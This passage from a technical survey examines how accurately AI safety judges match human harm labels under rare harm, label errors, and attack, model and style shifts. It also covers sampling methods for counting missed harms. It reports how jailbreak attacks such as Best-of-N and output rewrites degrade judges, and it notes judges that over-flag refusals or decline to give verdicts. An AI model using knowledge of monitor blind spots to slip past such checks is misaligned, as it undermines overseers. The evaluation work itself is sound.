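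A bias that the judge shares with the labellers is harder to find. If both mistake a dialect for rudeness, they agree on the wrong label, and no statistic calculated from those labels can reveal the error. Omar and colleagues say this limits every test that relies on human annotations. The risk is greater when the judge has learned from labels by similar people, or when the labellers have all studied the same flawed examples. To find such a bias, the team needs labels from different people, or test cases whose correct labels it already knows.

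*Chain of Risk* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) uses this benchmark in safety research. Two language models scored the reasoning and answers of 15 AI models on 20 safety principles, using about 41,000 prompts per model. On 80 samples that three people also scored, the judges agreed with the humans at least as well as the humans agreed with each other. The 80 samples produced 1,600 scores, but the 20 scores for each text are not independent, so this check is weaker than one with 1,600 independent scores.

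### Formal tests for replacing a labeller

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a statistical test that compares a judge with individual human annotators. It needs labels from at least three people, typically on 50 to 100 items. The researcher leaves out one person at a time and checks, for each item, whether the judge or that person agrees better with the others. A tie counts as a win for both. The judge beats a person if its share of wins is significantly higher than the person's share minus an allowance for the lower cost of automated labels. The suggested allowance is 0.1 for crowd workers and 0.2 for experts. A judge passes if it beats at least half of the people. Across ten datasets, from restaurant reviews to images of skin lesions, at least one of six language models passed on nine, though sometimes only with examples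 in its prompt.

This allowance causes trouble when harm is rare. Suppose three people agree perfectly that 2 of 100 outputs are harmful, and the judge is a program that never flags anything. The program agrees with the others as well as each person does on 98 outputs and does worse on two, so it scores 0.98 and the person scores 1.00. With an allowance of 0.1, the program passes without finding any harm. Calderon and colleagues propose a modification for imbalanced labels, and anyone testing a harm judge should use it or add harmful cases. They also prove that, for yes-or-no labels, a judge that always predicts the majority vote gets the highest possible score. Such a judge never represents the minority's view, which is a serious drawback if the disagreement is real.

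Omar and colleagues, three of whom also wrote the earlier test, adapted it for data in which different people label different items. The new test repeatedly draws three human labels per item, replaces one with the judge's label and compares Krippendorff's alpha before and after. By default, a judge can increase disagreement (1 minus alpha) by up to a tenth and still pass. The program that never flags would fail this test, because it would lower alpha from 1 to about 0.49. The test also did well on a set of images with known correct labels, passing eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the humans and none of the 36 less accurate ones.

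Results on harm were less encouraging. On DICES, 10 of 11 language models reduced agreement when they replaced one human, and only Gemma 3 12B raised it, from 0.20 to 0.22. On Measuring Hate Speech, another dataset, no model passed. Across all 20 datasets, models passed in 71 of 201 cases with a standard prompt, and in 95 with the best prompt for each case. A pass means less when people disagree strongly, because the test then permits a larger loss of agreement. At the level of disagreement in DICES, alpha could fall from 0.20 to 0.12 and still be within the margin. In simulations with two groups of labellers with different views, a judge that followed the larger group usually passed, whatever the smaller group thought. Omar and colleagues suggest running the test separately for each group when both views matter.

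### What label errors do to recall and specificity

A small rate of random labelling errors can badly distort an estimate of recall when harm is rare. Suppose that 200 of 10,000 outputs are truly harmful and that a labeller mislabels 2% of the harmful outputs and 2% of the harmless ones. The labeller correctly marks 196 harmful outputs as harmful but also marks 196 harmless ones as harmful, so half of the "harmful" labels are false. Among the outputs labelled harmful, the example judge flags 80% of the truly harmful ones and 5% of the harmless ones. Its measured recall is 0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.425, about half its true value. Its measured specificity remains about 0.95 because nearly all of the "harmless" labels are correct.

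In general, if P is the share of "harmful" labels that are correct,

measured recall = P × recall + (1 − P) × (1 − specificity).

Missed harms distort these two measures much less. If the labeller never wrongly marked an output as harmful but missed a random 20% of real harms, the judge's measured recall would still be 0.80, though the estimated prevalence would fall from 2% to 1.6%.

The formula assumes that the judge and the labeller make mistakes independently. If they tend to make mistakes on the same outputs, label errors can make the judge look more accurate than it is. In the extreme case, where the judge flags all 196 mislabelled outputs, its measured recall is 0.90, which is higher than its true recall.

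A team could reduce random errors with more labels or with expert adjudication, in which a specialist reviews doubtful labels and makes the final decision. The table compares these options, assuming errors are independent and experts are always right.

| Reference labels | Outputs labelled harmful | Measured recall | Additional work |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One labeller | 392 | 0.43 | None |
| Majority of three labellers | 211 | 0.76 | About 10,400 labels |
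| One labeller, with experts checking every "harmful" label | 196 | 0.80 | 392 expert reviews |

The majority vote needs about 10,400 more labels even if the third person labels only the outputs on which the first two disagree. Expert review would therefore be cheaper here even if each review cost 25 times as much as an ordinary label. The experts should check all the "harmful" labels, including those that match the judge's verdict. If they check only the mismatches, every correction changes a label to match the judge's verdict, and the mistakes the judge shares with the labeller stay uncorrected.

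Adjudication is less valuable for choosing between two judges. Independent label errors multiply every judge's J by the same factor, P + Q − 1, where Q is the share of "harmless" labels that are correct. In the example, the factor is about 0.5, so the judge's J falls from 0.75 to 0.37, but a better judge would still have the higher J in a large enough sample. In Guerdan and colleagues' simulations, too, rater errors usually had little effect on which judge was selected, but they distorted estimates of prevalence. Expert review is therefore most useful when a team will publish a harm rate or use the measured recall to correct one. If people disagree because their values differ, an expert's decision only substitutes one view for another, so the team should report the split or each group's results.

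## How well do current judges match human labels, and does the match carry over?

In most checks published in 2025 and 2026, harm judges matched human labels on 80% to 97% of outputs. One large audit, *A Coin Flip for Safety*, found four judges barely better than guessing. These results are compatible because the audit's labellers read only outputs that another judge had already flagged. But the gap raises the question of how far a good score on one set of outputs applies to another.

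### Small checks in recent safety papers

Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, complains that researchers rarely check the judge behind an attack success rate. Several recent papers do check their judges. *ScopeBench* (2026) tests how models handle cultural norms, *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) tests models that work with images and tools, and *MUSE* (2026) is a platform for safety tests across several media. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) concerns safety training, and *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) concerns models whose reasoning and final answer differ in safety. The table also includes new figures from two papers mentioned earlier.

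| Check | Judge | Outputs | Human labels | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---:|
| *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* | GPT-5.2 | 100, drawn at random | Annotators using the judge's rubric | 97% |
| *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* | Qwen3Guard | 100 from one model | Majority vote | 95% |
| *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* | GPT-4o mini | 200, half of them flagged by this judge | Two authors, blind | 93% |
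| Same outputs | Claude Sonnet 5 | Same | Same | 82% |
| *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 185, with extra unsafe ones | One annotator, blind | kappa 0.86 |
| Li and colleagues | Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini Flash 3 | 80, balanced | Three annotators | kappa 0.74 |
| *ScopeBench* | GPT-5.5 | 200 | Two annotators, adjudicated | kappa 0.72 |
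| *MUSE* | GPT-5.2 | 140, stratified by the judge's verdict | Annotators, 50 outputs labelled twice | kappa 0.61 |

GPT-5.2 has both the strongest and the weakest result in the table. The 97% has a 95% interval of about 92% to 99%, and how meaningful it is depends on how many of the 100 responses were harmful. If only five were, a program that never flags anything would have matched 95 of the human labels. The lower figure is not as bad as it looks, because two people who labelled the same outputs for *MUSE* had a kappa of only 0.56 with each other. But that comparison depends on where the researchers split their five-level scale. At another cut-off, the judge had a kappa of 0.57 and the two people had 0.69.

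A newer judge doesn't necessarily match a team's labels better. Claude Sonnet 5 matched far fewer of the labels in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* than GPT-4o mini did using the same rubric. An agreement figure can't show whether Sonnet 5 made mistakes or applied the rubric differently from the two authors who did the labelling.

More of GPT-4o mini's 14 errors were missed harmful responses than false alarms, so at least 8 of the 100 responses it passed were harmful. The paper describes the judge's harm rates as mild underestimates, but the underestimate may be larger. If the judge passes 90% of the responses in a test and 8% of those are harmful, the measured harm rate will be 10% when the true rate is about 17%.

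The choice of outputs can also lower a judge's score. For *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), two researchers labelled 240 responses, deliberately including many on which automatic judges disagreed. When two judges disagree about a response with a clear label, one must be wrong, so such a sample contains more errors than a random one. GPT-4o matched 103 of the 132 clear labels (about 78%) and Llama Guard matched 102 (about 77%). The other 108 responses were still ambiguous after the researchers reconciled their labels, so they couldn't be used to score the judges.

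### Two audits with full confusion tables

In *SARSteer*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) present a method that makes audio language models refuse harmful spoken requests. They used a language-model judge to count successful attacks and checked its verdicts against human labels for 500 responses from five models. The annotators did not know which model or defence was used, or what verdict the judge gave.

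| | Judge flags | Judge passes | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Unsafe by human label | 183 | 3 | 186 |
| Safe by human label | 43 | 271 | 314 |
| Total | 226 | 274 | 500 |

Agreement is 90.8% and kappa is 0.81. The judge's recall is 0.98, but its specificity is only 0.86, so its harm rate is 45%, compared with 37% from the human labels. In all 43 false alarms, the model clearly refuses and then adds something harmless on the same topic, such as why the request is dangerous or a legal alternative. Lin and colleagues conclude that their attack success rates are upper bounds. This is correct for responses like these, because at the measured error rates false alarms outnumber misses unless about 90% or more of responses are harmful.

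The judge's specificity evidently differs between test sets in the same paper. A judge that wrongly flags 14% of safe responses should flag about 14% of responses even from a model that is never harmful. But on AdvBench-audio, another set of spoken requests, it flagged only 2.9% of Qwen2-Audio's responses without the defence and 0.6% with it. It must have wrongly flagged a much smaller share of safe responses there, perhaps because the model's refusals contained less explanation. Correcting the AdvBench-audio results with the specificity from the 500 responses would give negative harm rates.

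In *UDHRBench*, Raad, Morssy and colleagues (2026) asked four chatbots 1,124 questions about the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Two of the researchers, with backgrounds in human rights, political science and ethics, wrote the questions and labelled the answers. They agreed on 82% of the 270 answers that both labelled. Four language models then judged 3,356 answers that the researchers had labelled as clearly aligned or clearly misaligned with the Declaration. Of these, 33% were labelled misaligned. The table gives the results when the judges had detailed instructions but no examples. Its last column covers another 711 answers, which the researchers had labelled "partially aligned".

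| Judge | Accuracy | Recall | Specificity | Clear answers flagged | Borderline answers flagged |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o mini | 89% | 0.90 | 0.89 | 37% | 62% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 88% | 0.82 | 0.91 | 33% | 55% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 89% | 0.79 | 0.93 | 30% | 47% |
| Fanar | 85% | 0.26 | 0.99 | 6% | 9% |

Gemini's harm rate is almost exactly right even though 393 of its verdicts are wrong, because its misses and false alarms nearly cancel. GPT-4o mini and Grok have similar accuracy but err in opposite directions. They differ more on the borderline answers, which the accuracy figures leave out. The judges' 89% accuracy therefore can't be compared with the researchers' 82% agreement with each other, which includes borderline answers. The counts also vary within the paper, whose summary table has 794 borderline answers instead of 711 and 3,561 clear ones instead of 3,356.

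Fanar, a Qatari model, has an accuracy of 85% although it misses three quarters of the misaligned answers. Its safety filter blocked many requests for a verdict. Its totals and those of the other judges imply that it gave no verdict on 61% of the misaligned answers and 20% of the aligned ones. Misaligned answers therefore make up only 19% of those it judged, so its accuracy was measured on an easier set. Four worked examples in the prompt raised Fanar's recall to 0.45 but hardly changed the other judges' results.

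Some of the reference labels are open to dispute. One question was whether police should patrol some neighbourhoods more heavily because of crime statistics. Three chatbots answered yes, and the researchers labelled all three answers misaligned because heavier patrols can produce the arrests that are then used to justify them. Many careful readers would probably disagree with that label.

### Violence is easier to judge than financial advice

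Judges also agree with each other much more about some harms than others. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) had six language models judge 300 exchanges about advice in regulated fields, such as finance, and automated decisions about people. They added 56 exchanges about violence and other overt harms. GPT-4o mini wrote all the responses, and the researchers also machine-translated every exchange into five languages.

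The judges agreed 92% of the time on whether the English responses about violence and other overt harms were safe, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.60. They agreed 74% of the time on the responses about advice and automated decisions, with an alpha of −0.04, slightly worse than chance. Claude Haiku 4.5 probably caused much of this disagreement. It labeled most of these responses unsafe, on the grounds that a language model should not give such advice, while the other judges labeled most of them safe.

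The study has no human labels, so it can't show which judge was right, but its disagreement rates do limit how accurate the six judges can be on average. When two judges disagree on a yes-or-no question, one of them must differ from the reference label. The judges disagreed on 26% of verdicts, averaged over all pairs, so their average error rate is at least 13%. For violence and other overt harms, the minimum is 4%. The true error rates could be much higher, since all six judges can make the same mistake.

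Individual judges could also be inconsistent across languages. Gemini 2.5 Flash called one response safe in English but unsafe in Hindi because the Hindi version lacked a warning, although the English original had no warning either. GPT-4o mini always gave the same safety verdict on advice in all six languages. This consistency doesn't show that its verdicts were accurate, because a judge that passed every response would be just as consistent.

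### How a shift lowers accuracy

A judge's recall and specificity are averages over different kinds of output, so they change when the mixture changes. Suppose the example judge wrongly flags 2% of ordinary harmless outputs, but 32% of refusals that go on to discuss the topic. If such refusals make up a tenth of the harmless outputs in the validation set, the false positive rate is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 32% = 5%, which gives the specificity of 0.95. If a team then tests a new model for which such refusals make up half of the harmless outputs, the false positive rate rises to 17%. At a true prevalence of 2%, the reported harm rate rises from 6.5% to 18.3%, even though the judge hasn't changed. Rerunning the judge on the old validation set wouldn't reveal the problem, because its specificity there would still be 0.95.

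*A Coin Flip for Safety* distinguishes three such shifts:

- An attack shift occurs because outputs that a model produces under attack can be garbled or otherwise unlike the harmful outputs on which developers trained and tested the judge.
- A model shift occurs because models differ in how they refuse, hedge and comply.
- A data shift occurs because some types of request are harder to judge. Subtle propaganda, for instance, may be harder to recognise than explicit violence.

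If the validation set contains enough of every kind of output, a team can measure the error rate for each kind and reweight these rates for a new mixture. If a kind is missing, the team has to label new outputs. Shifts can also combine, so a judge that is accurate on each model's usual style and on each attack against one model might still fail on a particular pairing of model and attack.

In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) changed only the style of the outputs. They had a language model rewrite 100 responses in three other styles while keeping the meaning the same. Half of the original responses were harmful, according to a majority vote of three people. A person who labelled the new versions without seeing any judge's verdicts agreed with the original labels 99% to 100% of the time, so any substantial change in accuracy came from the judges. The table gives the results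 for the style that increased misses the most.

| Judge | Misses: original | Misses: new style | False alarms: original | False alarms: new style |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| HarmBench classifier | 12% | 36% | 22% | 14% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 70% | 10% | 4% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% | 12% | 6% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% | 2% | 12% | 18% |

The HarmBench classifier, which belongs to a widely used set of harmful requests, missed three times as much harm in the new style. WildGuard also missed more harm, but its accuracy fell only from 93% to 91% because it raised fewer false alarms, so a team that tracked accuracy alone would have overlooked the change. Each percentage comes from only 50 responses, so WildGuard's increase from 1 missed response to 6 could be chance. The HarmBench classifier's increase from 6 to 18 is more convincing. The other two styles had smaller effects, and one of them slightly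 improved the accuracy of all four judges.

### The coin-flip audit

*A Coin Flip for Safety* tested all three shifts together. The study put 100 of HarmBench's 400 requests to four open models (Gemma 3 1B, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3 32B), both directly and using four attacks (GCG, GCG-REINFORCE, Best-of-N and PAIR). An automatic judge, StrongREJECT, scored all the outputs, and people labelled only outputs it had flagged.

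The labellers used a scale from 1 (clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance) and counted 3 and above as harmful. They rated whether the model complied, so instructions that would fail in practice could still count as harmful. The researchers labelled 2,370 outputs themselves and hired people through Labelbox to label 4,272 more. The total of 6,642 matches the abstracts of both the preprint and the version presented at the ICML 2026 conference, so the 6,442 in the preprint's introduction looks like a mistake.

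The class shares contain a more serious inconsistency. The preprint gives 1,437 harmful outputs as 78% and 5,205 harmless ones as 22%. The counts are probably right and the percentages swapped, because the preprint also reports that the number of outputs falls with each step up the scale, which would limit the three harmful levels to at most 60% of the outputs. If the counts are right, nearly four in five of the labelled outputs were false alarms by StrongREJECT.

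Four other judges (Aegis-Guard, the HarmBench classifier, JailJudge and Llama Guard 3) then classified the labelled outputs. For each combination of model and test condition, the researchers kept equal numbers of harmful and harmless outputs, 2,746 in total, so guessing would score 50%. The four judges averaged 57% according to the text, or 53% according to a figure caption. A different cut-off would not have helped much. On outputs from Llama 3.1 8B, JailJudge's area under the ROC curve ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 across the test conditions.

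Label errors can't explain accuracy this low. The researchers reviewed 90 of the hired labellers' assignments and agreed with 95% of them. If 5% of all labels were wrong, correcting them would raise the judges' average accuracy from 57% to only about 58%, assuming the judges and labellers err independently.

The audit is strong evidence that accuracy was low overall, but weaker evidence that a particular model or attack was harder to judge. For direct requests, the HarmBench classifier scored 45% on outputs from Llama 3.1 8B and 58% on outputs from Gemma 3 27B. The balanced set averages 137 outputs for each of the 20 combinations of model and attack, so a judge with a true accuracy of 53% could easily score anywhere from 45% to 61%.

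### Does "near chance" describe all outputs?

StrongREJECT removed most of the easy cases before anyone labelled them. Models under attack still refuse most of the time, and most judges classify plain refusals correctly. One judge had already misclassified the remaining harmless outputs, so others are likely to misclassify them too.

If another judge screens the usual 10,000 outputs and people label only those it flags, the example judge could score 57% in the audit despite its recall of 0.80 and specificity of 0.95.

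| Screening judge | Harmful outputs | Flagged by example judge | Harmless outputs | Flagged by example judge |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Flags (people label these) | 156 | 131 | 554 | 388 |
| Passes (nobody labels these) | 44 | 29 | 9,246 | 102 |
| Total | 200 | 160 | 9,800 | 490 |

Among the labelled outputs, the example judge flags 84% of the harmful ones but passes only 30% of the harmless ones, so it scores 57% on a balanced subset. Across all 10,000 outputs, the average of its recall and specificity is 87.5%. The example shows that the audit's design can't distinguish a poor judge from a decent one that shares the screening judge's weaknesses, but its counts are invented and aren't evidence that the audited judges are this good. The audited judges' recall over all outputs is also unknown, because nobody looked for harm among the outputs that StrongREJECT passed.

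The audit does show that these judges were little use for checking StrongREJECT's flags. Combining them didn't solve the problem, since they sometimes agreed almost unanimously on the wrong verdict. Such errors are a serious problem for research on attacks, where every reported success starts as a flag. But all four judges date from 2024 or earlier, and the study tested no general-purpose model such as GPT-5.2 as a judge, so it's unclear how well newer judges would do on the same outputs.

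### Attack success after correction

The researchers also multiplied each attack success rate by the judge's precision, to remove the share of successes that were false alarms. In the case they highlight, Best-of-N had the highest success rate before this correction and the lowest after it, which shows that an attack can look strongest because it produces the most false alarms.

The number of outputs per request helps explain this. In the Best-of-N condition, the judge scored up to 10,000 outputs for one request, and researchers normally count an attack as successful if the judge flags any of them. Even the example judge, with its false positive rate of 5%, has a 92% chance of flagging at least one of 50 harmless outputs if its errors are independent. The errors probably aren't independent, because outputs for the same request resemble each other, but the chance still rises with every output.

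Multiplying the judge's harm rate by its precision removes false alarms but doesn't add the harmful outputs that the judge missed. The example judge's 6.5% becomes 6.5% × 0.246 = 1.6%, while the true rate is 2%. If the judge misses more harm under one attack than under another, the corrected ranking of the attacks can be wrong too.

Multiplying a success rate per request by the precision of a single output could also understate an attack that produces many flagged outputs per request. If precision is 22%, roughly the share of harmful outputs among those the audit's labellers read, a single flagged output has a 22% chance of being harmful. The chance that at least one of five is harmful would be 71% if the outputs were independent. The researchers recognise that the number of flagged outputs matters and recommend collecting several per request. The reversal for Best-of-N is therefore good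 evidence that false alarms can distort a comparison of attacks, but weak evidence that Best-of-N is the least effective attack.

They also propose keeping only the 41 requests on which the judges were most accurate, which raises average accuracy to 70%. Part of that gain is probably luck, because they used the same labels to choose the requests and to measure the improvement. A test limited to those requests would also leave out the harms that judges are worst at recognising.

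## How can missed harms be counted when harm is rare?

A harm judge's false alarms are easy to find because they are among the outputs it flagged. Missed harms are among the outputs it passed, which usually far outnumber the flagged ones. The example judge passes 9,350 of 10,000 outputs, and only 40 of those, about one in 234, are harmful. This makes recall the hardest of the judge's error rates to measure.

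The simplest design is to label a random sample of all the outputs. If 2% of outputs are harmful, a sample of 500 contains about ten harmful ones. If the judge catches eight of the ten, its estimated recall is 80%, but the 95% interval runs from 49% to 94%. The same sample contains about 490 harmless outputs, enough to measure specificity to within about two percentage points. Measuring recall to within five points would take about 250 harmful outputs, and labelers would have to read roughly 12,300 outputs to find them.

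### Why labels for flagged outputs are not enough

Teams often label only the outputs the judge flagged, since most of the harm is there. If a team labels all 650 flagged outputs and finds 160 harmful ones, it knows that the judge's precision is 24.6%. Precision would be the same however many harmful outputs the judge missed, but recall would be 100% if it missed none, 80% if it missed 40 and 29% if it missed 400. Recall within the labelled set is always 100%, because the judge flagged every output in it. For the same reason, the labels in *A Coin Flip for Safety* can't show how much harm StrongREJECT missed.

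Adding some unflagged outputs removes the bias only if the team also weights the results. Suppose it labels 250 flagged outputs, of which about 62 are harmful, and 250 unflagged outputs, of which about one is. Without weights, recall comes out at 98%, and specificity at 57% because the set contains far too many of the judge's false alarms. To correct both figures, the team should count each flagged output as 650/250 = 2.6 outputs and each unflagged one as 9,350/250 = 37.4. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* checked 100 flagged and 100 passed responses, so calculating recall from that check would require similar weights.

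### Sampling what the judge passed

A more direct design is to draw a random sample from the unflagged outputs only. The estimates are

missed harms = unflagged outputs × share of the sample that is harmful,

recall = hits / (hits + missed harms).

The first estimate is unbiased, meaning it is right on average over repeated samples, if the selection is random and the labels are correct. Lawyers use the same approach when software has sorted documents for a court case. They sample the documents the software rejected and call the share that is relevant "elusion".

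The standard error of an estimate is how far it typically falls from the truth. If a share p of N unflagged outputs is harmful and n of them are checked by hand, the estimated number of missed harms has a standard error of N × √(p(1 − p)/n). In the example, 40 of the 9,350 unflagged outputs are harmful, so with 500 labels the standard error is 9,350 × √(0.00428 × 0.99572/500), or about 27.

A sample of 500 should contain about two missed harms. Each one found represents 18.7 in the full set, so the estimated total can only be 0, 19, 37, 56 and so on, which corresponds to a recall of 100%, 90%, 81% or 74%. About 12% of such audits would find no missed harms. Even that result suggests, with 95% confidence, that the judge missed no more than about 56. If the audit finds two, the 95% interval is 10 to 135 missed harms, or a recall of 94% to 54%.

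These intervals treat the 160 hits as known, but the team doesn't need to label all 650 flagged outputs. Labelling 100 of them would estimate the number of hits with a standard error of about 28. This would add little to the uncertainty in recall, because on its own it would shift recall by about 3 percentage points, while the uncertainty in the number of missed harms shifts it by about 11.

Label errors are a bigger problem. A labeller who wrongly marks 2% of harmless outputs as harmful would add about 186 false misses to the 40 real ones. Experts should therefore again check every "harmful" label.

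### Stratification and Neyman allocation

If the judge gives scores, the team can look harder where misses are more likely. In the example, the 935 unflagged outputs with the highest scores contain 30 of the missed harms (3.2%), and the other 8,415 contain 10 (0.12%). Stratified sampling means drawing a separate random sample from each of these groups, or strata. The team multiplies the harmful share of each sample by the size of its stratum and adds the results:

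missed harms = 935 × share harmful in the first sample + 8,415 × share harmful in the second.

This estimate is also unbiased however the team divides its labels, as long as it samples both strata, but the division affects the standard error. A rule Jerzy Neyman published in 1934 minimises the standard error by giving each stratum labels in proportion to N × √(p(1 − p)), its size multiplied by the standard deviation of its labels. This product is 165 for the higher-scored stratum and 290 for the other, so the higher-scored stratum gets 165/455 of the 500 labels, or 181. The standard error is then 455/√500, or about 20.

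| How the team divides 500 labels | Higher-scored outputs | Other unflagged outputs | Standard error of number missed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One random sample | about 50 | about 450 | 27.3 |
| In proportion to stratum size | 50 | 450 | 27.0 |
| Equally | 250 | 250 | 21.1 |
| Neyman allocation | 181 | 319 | 20.3 |

Dividing the outputs into strata barely helps if the team samples each stratum in proportion to its size. Almost all of the gain comes from oversampling the higher-scored outputs, and splitting the labels equally among the strata achieves most of it. With Neyman allocation, the team should find about six missed harms instead of two. A single random sample would need about 900 labels to reach the same standard error.

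Even so, a standard error of 20 gives a 95% interval of roughly 0 to 80 missed harms, or a recall of 67% to 100%. With an audit of this size, the team couldn't reliably distinguish a judge that missed 40 harms from one that missed 70. The uncertainty would carry over to any harm rate the team later corrects with this recall.

Estimating the number of missed harms to within 20% would take about 12,400 labels under Neyman allocation if the outputs came from a very large population with the same rates. The example has only 9,350 unflagged outputs, so the calculation needs a finite-population correction, which the figures above ignore, to account for labelled outputs no longer being uncertain. With this correction, the team could reach the same precision by labelling all 935 higher-scored outputs and about 3,150 of the others, together still more than two fifths of the unflagged outputs.

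### What if the scores are poor?

Wei, Zufall and Jia (2024) point out in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* that a poor classifier can make a stratified estimate less efficient but can't bias it. The classifier affects only how many outputs people read from each stratum. People judge whether those outputs are harmful, and the weights correct for the unequal sampling.

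Suppose the judge's scores were useless, so that the 935 higher-scored outputs held only 4 of the 40 missed harms. If a team trusted the scores and divided its labels 181 to 319, its estimates would still average 40, the true number, but their standard error would be about 31, higher than the 27 it would get by ignoring the scores.

This guarantee fails if some outputs have no chance of being sampled. If the team assumed that low-scored outputs were safe and labelled only the higher-scored ones, its estimates would average 30, however many labels it collected.

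### Importance sampling

Instead of forming strata, a team can give every output its own chance of selection. This is importance sampling, and YouTube has used it to estimate how many of its videos break its rules. Liu (2019), in *Estimating the prevalence of rare events*, explains the method. If an output makes up a share p of the population and has a chance q of selection at each draw, then

estimated prevalence = (1/n) × the sum of p/q over the harmful outputs in the sample.

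Dividing by q gives more weight to sampled outputs that had a small chance of selection. The estimate is unbiased if every harmful output has some chance of selection. Liu shows that the best selection probability is proportional to p × √g, where g is the share of outputs with the same score that are harmful. In the example, each higher-scored output should be about 5.2 times as likely to be drawn as each of the other unflagged outputs. This gives about 183 draws from the higher-scored outputs and a standard error of 20, almost the same as under Neyman allocation.

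Importance sampling is more useful when some outputs matter more than others. If YouTube is estimating what share of its views go to violating videos, p is a video's share of all views. A popular video should then be more likely to be sampled than an obscure one with the same score.

Missing reviews can bias the estimate. Suppose the reviewers start with the highest scores and have finished all the higher-scored outputs but only half of the others when the team calculates its result. Dividing by the number of completed reviews would give an average estimate of 51 missed harms instead of 40. Liu corrects for this with post-stratification, which takes the harmful share of the reviewed outputs in each score range and weights it by the range's known size. The average estimate is then 40 again, provided that harmful and harmless outputs with the same score are equally likely to lack a review.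 If harmful outputs take longer to verify, no reweighting will fix the estimate, and Liu recommends waiting until few reviews are missing.

Scores can also become outdated, especially when people are trying to evade the classifier. If past samples contain no harm below a certain score, the formula would give outputs below that score no chance of selection, and the team would never discover harm that later appeared there. Liu therefore recommends a "defensive" mixture that draws between 10% and 50% of the sample from the whole population, regardless of score. If the share is 10%, no output can count for more than ten times its normal weight.

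Finally, an audit that misses some of the harm can seem unusually precise. About 68% of audits that divide 500 labels by Neyman's rule would find none of the ten harms among the lower-scored outputs. The estimated standard error would then be around 12 instead of 20, because the team would have seen no variation in that stratum. In Liu's simulations, confidence intervals based on the normal distribution also performed poorly until the sample reached about 100,000. A Wilson interval adapted to stratified samples performed better, but was slightly too wide for small samples.

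### Learning where to sample

Neyman allocation requires the harm rate in each stratum, which the team doesn't know before the audit. Kumar and Raj (2016), in *Classifier Risk Estimation under Limited Labeling Resources*, suggest labelling a small pilot sample in each stratum, estimating the variances from it and dividing the remaining labels accordingly. Their methods reduced the variance of estimated accuracy by over 65% in several cases, compared with simple random sampling. But accuracy is easier to estimate than recall, because every labelled output counts towards it. The pilot also has to be large enough to estimate the variances reliably while leaving enough labels to allocate.

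*Near Optimal Stratified Sampling* (Yu, Zhai and Sra, 2019) analyses two ways to divide labels among strata whose variances are unknown. The first, "explore-then-commit", labels a pilot sample and then gives each further label to the stratum where the estimated reduction in variance is largest. The second updates its estimates after every label and uses an upper confidence limit for each variance, which favours strata with few labels because their variances are less certain. With n labels and a fixed number of strata, the extra variance from not knowing the true variances falls roughly as 1/n², while the variance of the estimate itself falls as 1/n, so with enough labels the extra variance is a very small part of the total.

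Five hundred labels are not enough when harm is this rare. A pilot of 50 outputs from the lower-scored stratum has a 94% chance of containing no harm. If it contains none, the stratum's estimated variance is zero, and explore-then-commit would give the stratum no more labels. The audit would usually count none of the ten harms there, and its estimates would average about 32 missed harms instead of 40. This bias arises because the number of labels depends on what the first ones showed. The method with upper limits avoids this problem, but with so few labels its safety margin would probably be much larger than the variances, so it would divide the labels mainly by stratum size.

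Wei and colleagues use a simpler safeguard: they add one imaginary harmful output and one imaginary harmless one to each pilot before estimating its variance. If the example pilots found two harms among 50 higher-scored outputs and none among 50 others, this rule would assign 79 of the 500 labels to the higher-scored outputs and 421 to the others. The standard error would be about 23, compared with 27 for a single random sample. A team can rule out bias completely by using the pilot labels only to set the allocation, but that leaves fewer labels for the final estimate.

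### Audits on large platforms

These audits take a lot of work when violations are as rare as they are on YouTube. Liu calculates that keeping the relative error to 20% or less requires roughly 100 violating videos in the sample. For the rarer kinds of violation, a uniform sample usually contained none. Combining importance sampling with post-stratification more than tripled the number of violations in the sample and made the confidence interval over 30% narrower. Liu assumes that reviewers are always right, so these intervals don't account for label errors. Wei and colleagues report that Facebook and Snap also publish prevalence figures, though Facebook's exact method is unclear.

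A platform can estimate recall by combining its removal records with the prevalence of violations in the content still visible. Wei and colleagues propose this for the Digital Services Act, the European Union's law on online platforms. The Act requires platforms to publish "indicators of the accuracy" of their automated moderation but doesn't define accuracy, so a platform could comply with a figure that is barely informative. For example, Wei and colleagues ran a ten-keyword filter on 1.7 million comments from the Civil Comments dataset, 5.9% of them toxic. The filter's accuracy was nearly 95%, compared with 94% for removing nothing, but it found only a third of the toxic comments.

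One proposal is to interpret "accuracy" as precision and recall. It links precision to freedom of expression, since every false alarm removes legitimate speech, and recall to protection from discrimination, since every miss leaves harmful content online. A platform can estimate precision from a random sample of its removals. To estimate recall, the proposal is to score the visible content with a classifier, sort it by score into bins of equal size, and use pilot samples to decide how to divide the labels among the bins. In simulations on Civil Comments, the best version of this method saved up to half of the labels that random sampling needed.

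They also tested the method on personal attacks in six Reddit communities, with 50 labels in each of eight bins. Data on removed comments were incomplete, so they counted every removal as a correctly removed personal attack. Their recall figures are therefore upper bounds.

| Community | Attacks among visible comments | Comments removed | Recall at most | Labels for 20% precision: random | Labels for 20% precision: stratified |
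|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| r/politics | 7.00% | 0.77% | 10% | 1,401 | 1,033 |
| r/AskReddit | 4.75% | 0.70% | 13% | 2,142 | 1,425 |
| r/wow | 4.25% | 0.75% | 15% | 2,455 | 2,078 |
| r/pcmasterrace | 4.00% | 0.89% | 18% | 2,567 | 1,488 |
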